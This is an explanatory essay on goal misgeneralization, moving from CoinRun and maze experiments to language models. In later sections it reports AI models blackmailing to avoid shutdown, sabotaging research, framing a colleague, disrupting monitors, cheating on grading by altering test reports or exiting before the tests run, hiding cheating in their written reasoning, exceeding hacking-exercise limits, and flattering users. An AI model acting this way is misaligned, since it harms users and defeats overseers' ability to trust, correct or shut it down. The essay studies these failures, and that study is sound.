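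If levels where the coin is not at the end are much rarer than 2%, they may not help. Suppose the coin lies at the end in 999 training levels out of 1,000, and collecting it is worth 1. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 per level on average, so a training method that roughly maximises average reward may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. In the remaining level, the agent's regret can be as high as 1, so a method designed to reduce the largest regret will concentrate on that level.

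The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes average reward, but not training that approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In simulated grids, existing methods based on regret also did better, though they did not always find the behaviour the theory calls for. A designer who uses them still has to make sure that training can include levels with the coin elsewhere, and reward the right thing in those levels.

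Langosco and colleagues also adapted a game in which the proxy and the reward were less closely linked than in the coin experiment. An agent collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest, but it earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys had nothing to open. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

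Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal, but the agents treated it as a final one. How much harm this does depends on what the designer counts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in training, and 10 keys and 3 chests afterwards, so seven of the keys become useless. If the agent eventually opens every chest, a designer who counts only opened chests loses nothing. But if each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, and gathering the seven useless keys takes 70 steps, a chest that the agent leaves until afterwards is worth about half as much.

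### Changing what the designer wanted

Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents had learned to head for the end of the level. Whether that behavior was wrong depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer had wanted a character that runs to the end of every level, and had put the coin there in training only to mark the place, the same behavior in the same levels would have been a success.

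| What the designer wants | Coin at the end | Coin in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | The agent succeeds | The agent fails unless the coin is on its way |
| The end of the level | The agent succeeds | The agent succeeds |

If the designer wants the agent to get the coin, moving the coin makes the same agent fail. Even with the coin moved, the agent could succeed if the designer wanted something else, which would be a different *F* in Singh and colleagues' formula. Anyone who calls the agent's goal a mistake therefore has to specify both the level and what the designer wants.

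The two early definitions can give different results for the designer who wants her agent to reach the end of the level but wrote a reward for coins. Read literally, the definition by low reward counts her agent as a case of goal misgeneralization, because it misses many coins. Langosco and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the reward expresses what the designer intends. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent has not misgeneralized, because it pursues the goal she intended, though only by luck.

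Perhaps an agent's training history could set the standard for judging its goal, whatever the designer wanted, much as past selection gives a heart the function of pumping. In CoinRun, the agent received its reward for touching the coin, not for reaching the end of the level. If somebody had moved the coin during training, the reward would have moved with it. So the agent learned to run right because doing so led to coins, and an agent that runs past a coin fails to do what training rewarded.

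It is fair to call the habit mismatched, as Nathan Cofnas defines the term, whatever anyone now wants from the agent. But a designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the level would be glad of the mismatch. The agent fails by the standard set by the habit's history, but that history gives her no reason to use that standard.

Some people object to the word "misgeneralization" because whether a goal has misgeneralized depends on what somebody intended. Nate Soares, in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, describes two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about something it would call making people happy, and when it becomes more capable, it locks each person in a cell and drugs them with opiates. The second never cared about happiness and was kind only because of a balance of other desires, such as desires for energy and memory, so it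 stops being kind when that balance shifts.

Soares thinks the word is misleading in both cases, and more so for the second system. An ape that becomes clever enough to invent contraception never had a concept of genetic fitness to misapply. Likewise, the CoinRun agent did not start out wanting coins and then get confused about where they were.

The objection is correct that such a system need not have made any error of its own. The word is still usable if it refers to a gap between what the designer meant and what the system does. Similarly, a misprint is an error because the printed text differs from what the author meant, even though a printing press can't understand the text. But the prefix makes it easy to forget whose intention sets the standard.

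Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. He treats the brain as a learning system, in which the drug would be good according to the built-in reward function but bad according to the person's learned values. Some people go further and change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. These people have learned the wrong goal by the standard of the built-in reward function, but they are behaving sensibly by their own, and most readers will side with them. Byrnes then asks readers to imagine themselves as the programmer who wrote the reward function. An agent that edits its own rewards may be doing what seems right to it, but the programmer can no longer easily predict what it will try to do.

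### Preferences that training left open

Sometimes the designer had no intention that covers the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. They call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Training had rewarded finding a yellow line, so nobody could tell from the reward alone whether the goal was the color or the shape.

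Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such open choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve of the agents learned to seek one object each. The other 96 learned to seek one and then trained on a second for another 3 million steps. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times. Some of the objects had colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

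Although training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, their choices formed a fairly consistent ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. They were correct for 89.73% of those pairs.

Agents kept some preferences from the first round of training after the second. An agent that had learned to seek red crosses and then black diamonds, for example, would still tend to favour red or cross-shaped things. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of training could therefore leave an agent with quite different preferences, so two agents trained on the same two tasks might behave differently in the same new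 maze.

These agents usually chose by shape over colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem had put colour first. The experiments used different objects and training, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature such agents will favour.

Brown and Young use the term "goal generalisation", not "goal misgeneralisation". The neutral term suits these mazes because nobody had wanted the agents to reach one object rather than the other, so neither choice was a mistake. If somebody later uses one of the agents to fetch anything red, its preference for crosses will become a fault, even though the agent has not changed.

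### Measuring a goal and inferring one

Like most researchers in this field, Brown and Young inferred agents' goals from their behavior and never observed a goal directly. Such inferences are useful for prediction, but more than one goal may fit the same choices. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of every level might be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall there.

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. In a small grid, they calculated how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, and how likely if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. When an agent reliably went to the place where its goal had been in training, its path was millions of times more likely if it had a goal than if it followed a fixed rule. The fixed rule was the somewhat more likely explanation for an agent that had memorised one route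 and wandered about when its starting point changed. This method separates a wrong goal from a loss of skill, but it still relies on behaviour, and the researchers have to supply the list of possible goals. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

The researchers also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. This was more direct evidence than the agent's choices, and it seemed to settle that the agent valued reaching the wall.

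To test whether the agent acted on its reward estimates, researchers made the wall passable. An agent that did so would have stopped at the wall or returned to it, but this one reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated rewards had learned to assign high value to the wall. A prediction based only on the estimates would therefore have been wrong, and a system built this way may not have a single goal.

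### Language models in new surroundings

Companies try to train language models to have a good character as well as skill. Whether that character persists in new surroundings became a practical question in 2025, when Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude mainly to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. That was enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once Claude could use software tools and act on its own. They think that Claude mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than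 Claude, which fits this explanation.

They then tried several ways to train the fault out of Claude Sonnet 4. In tests that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model at first misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values and reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that material reduced it to about 1%.

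The most efficient training hardly resembled the tests. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

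Training on scenarios close to the tests also weakened the connection between good behaviour in the tests and good behaviour elsewhere, much as moving the coin separated it from the end of the level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

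Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were unrelated to blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The results are encouraging, but they come from older models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

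Earlier training can also affect which values a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with the same fine-tuning could learn different values if their documents described different specs. As with the CoinRun levels, the examples fitted more than one goal, and here the researchers could influence which one the model learned.

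Anthropic has not found a dependable way to do this in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with the large differences Kutasov and colleagues found between kinds of training, but it suggests that their best results are not yet typical.

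Unwanted dispositions can spread beyond the tasks in which a model learned them. In an Anthropic study called *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The cheating was a form of specification gaming, also called reward hacking.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with models and tools that anyone can download. They gave four models hard programming problems and left three loopholes in the marking. A model could make every comparison come out as equal, end the program before the tests ran, or alter the test report to record a pass. In the instructions, they told some models about the loopholes and asked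 them not to use them. These models still learned to cheat in most runs. Others learned about the loopholes only from about 70,000 artificial documents. Of these, both sizes of Olmo learned to cheat, but neither size of GPT-OSS did.

The table gives the results for the Olmo models that had read the documents. The overall score combines several tests of misbehaviour.

| Model and run | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
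|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Some of these rates are alarming, but cheating may not account for all of them. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more when it could cheat than when it couldn't. The evidence is weaker for the smaller one, which drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even without loopholes. The larger model's score also rose after it read the documents, before it had cheated, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such rise. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the hints in the instructions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before. So learning to cheat only sometimes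 leads to wider misbehaviour.

Whether the cheating was a failure depends on the standard. It was an excellent strategy for earning marks in training, but useless for what the researchers would want from a programmer, because the program did not have to solve the problem. Framing a colleague is different, because nobody had rewarded the models for it. The low rates in most of the other tests make it hard to say that the models had acquired one new goal, such as a wish to do harm. They may have learned something less specific about what sort of character they were playing.

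A model's written reasoning may not show what goal it is pursuing. In some of these runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, and those models often cheated while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team is putting more effort into examining a model's internal activity. That may turn out to be better evidence, but the CoinRun agent that ran through the wall is a reason to check it against behaviour.

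Such problems have also occurred in systems in use. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its production models in 2026 and could not find a single root cause. Nothing in its pre-release checks had led it to expect incidents this severe. It has since added a test in which a hacking exercise cannot be solved within the permitted limits. A model that has learned to keep trying until it succeeds will do well when an exercise has a legitimate solution, but when none exists, the same persistence may lead it to break into something it was supposed to leave alone.

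### When users prefer what harms them

Companies that build the models don't want most of the dispositions above. Flattery is harder to deal with, because a company may gain from it. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users or praises them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

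The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one of them, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions and did not track what later happened to their friendships, but they are good evidence that users can prefer advice that serves them worse.

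If an assistant's success depends on keeping its users, a trait that harms them can spread. Suppose that a frank assistant and a flattering one start with 500 users each and gain no new ones. The frank one keeps 80% of its users each month, and the flattering one keeps 90%. After a year, the frank assistant has about 34 users left and the flattering one about 141. Flattery is adaptive here if the standard is market share, even if all 141 would have been better off with frank advice. The company that makes the flattering assistant may still not be thriving, since it has lost nearly three quarters of its users.

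Competition for users is only one way this happens. Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people rate flattering answers higher, training will make a model more flattering even if it has no rivals.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other rewards that kept flattery in check. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. The update did well when judged by users' ratings, but badly once its environment also included complaints and ridicule.

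Users had more success keeping the older model itself. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Many said they missed its warmth. Warmth is different from flattery, since a warm assistant can still tell someone to apologise to her sister. But a subscriber may not be able to tell whether she misses the warmth or the flattery, and the company earns the same fee in both cases.
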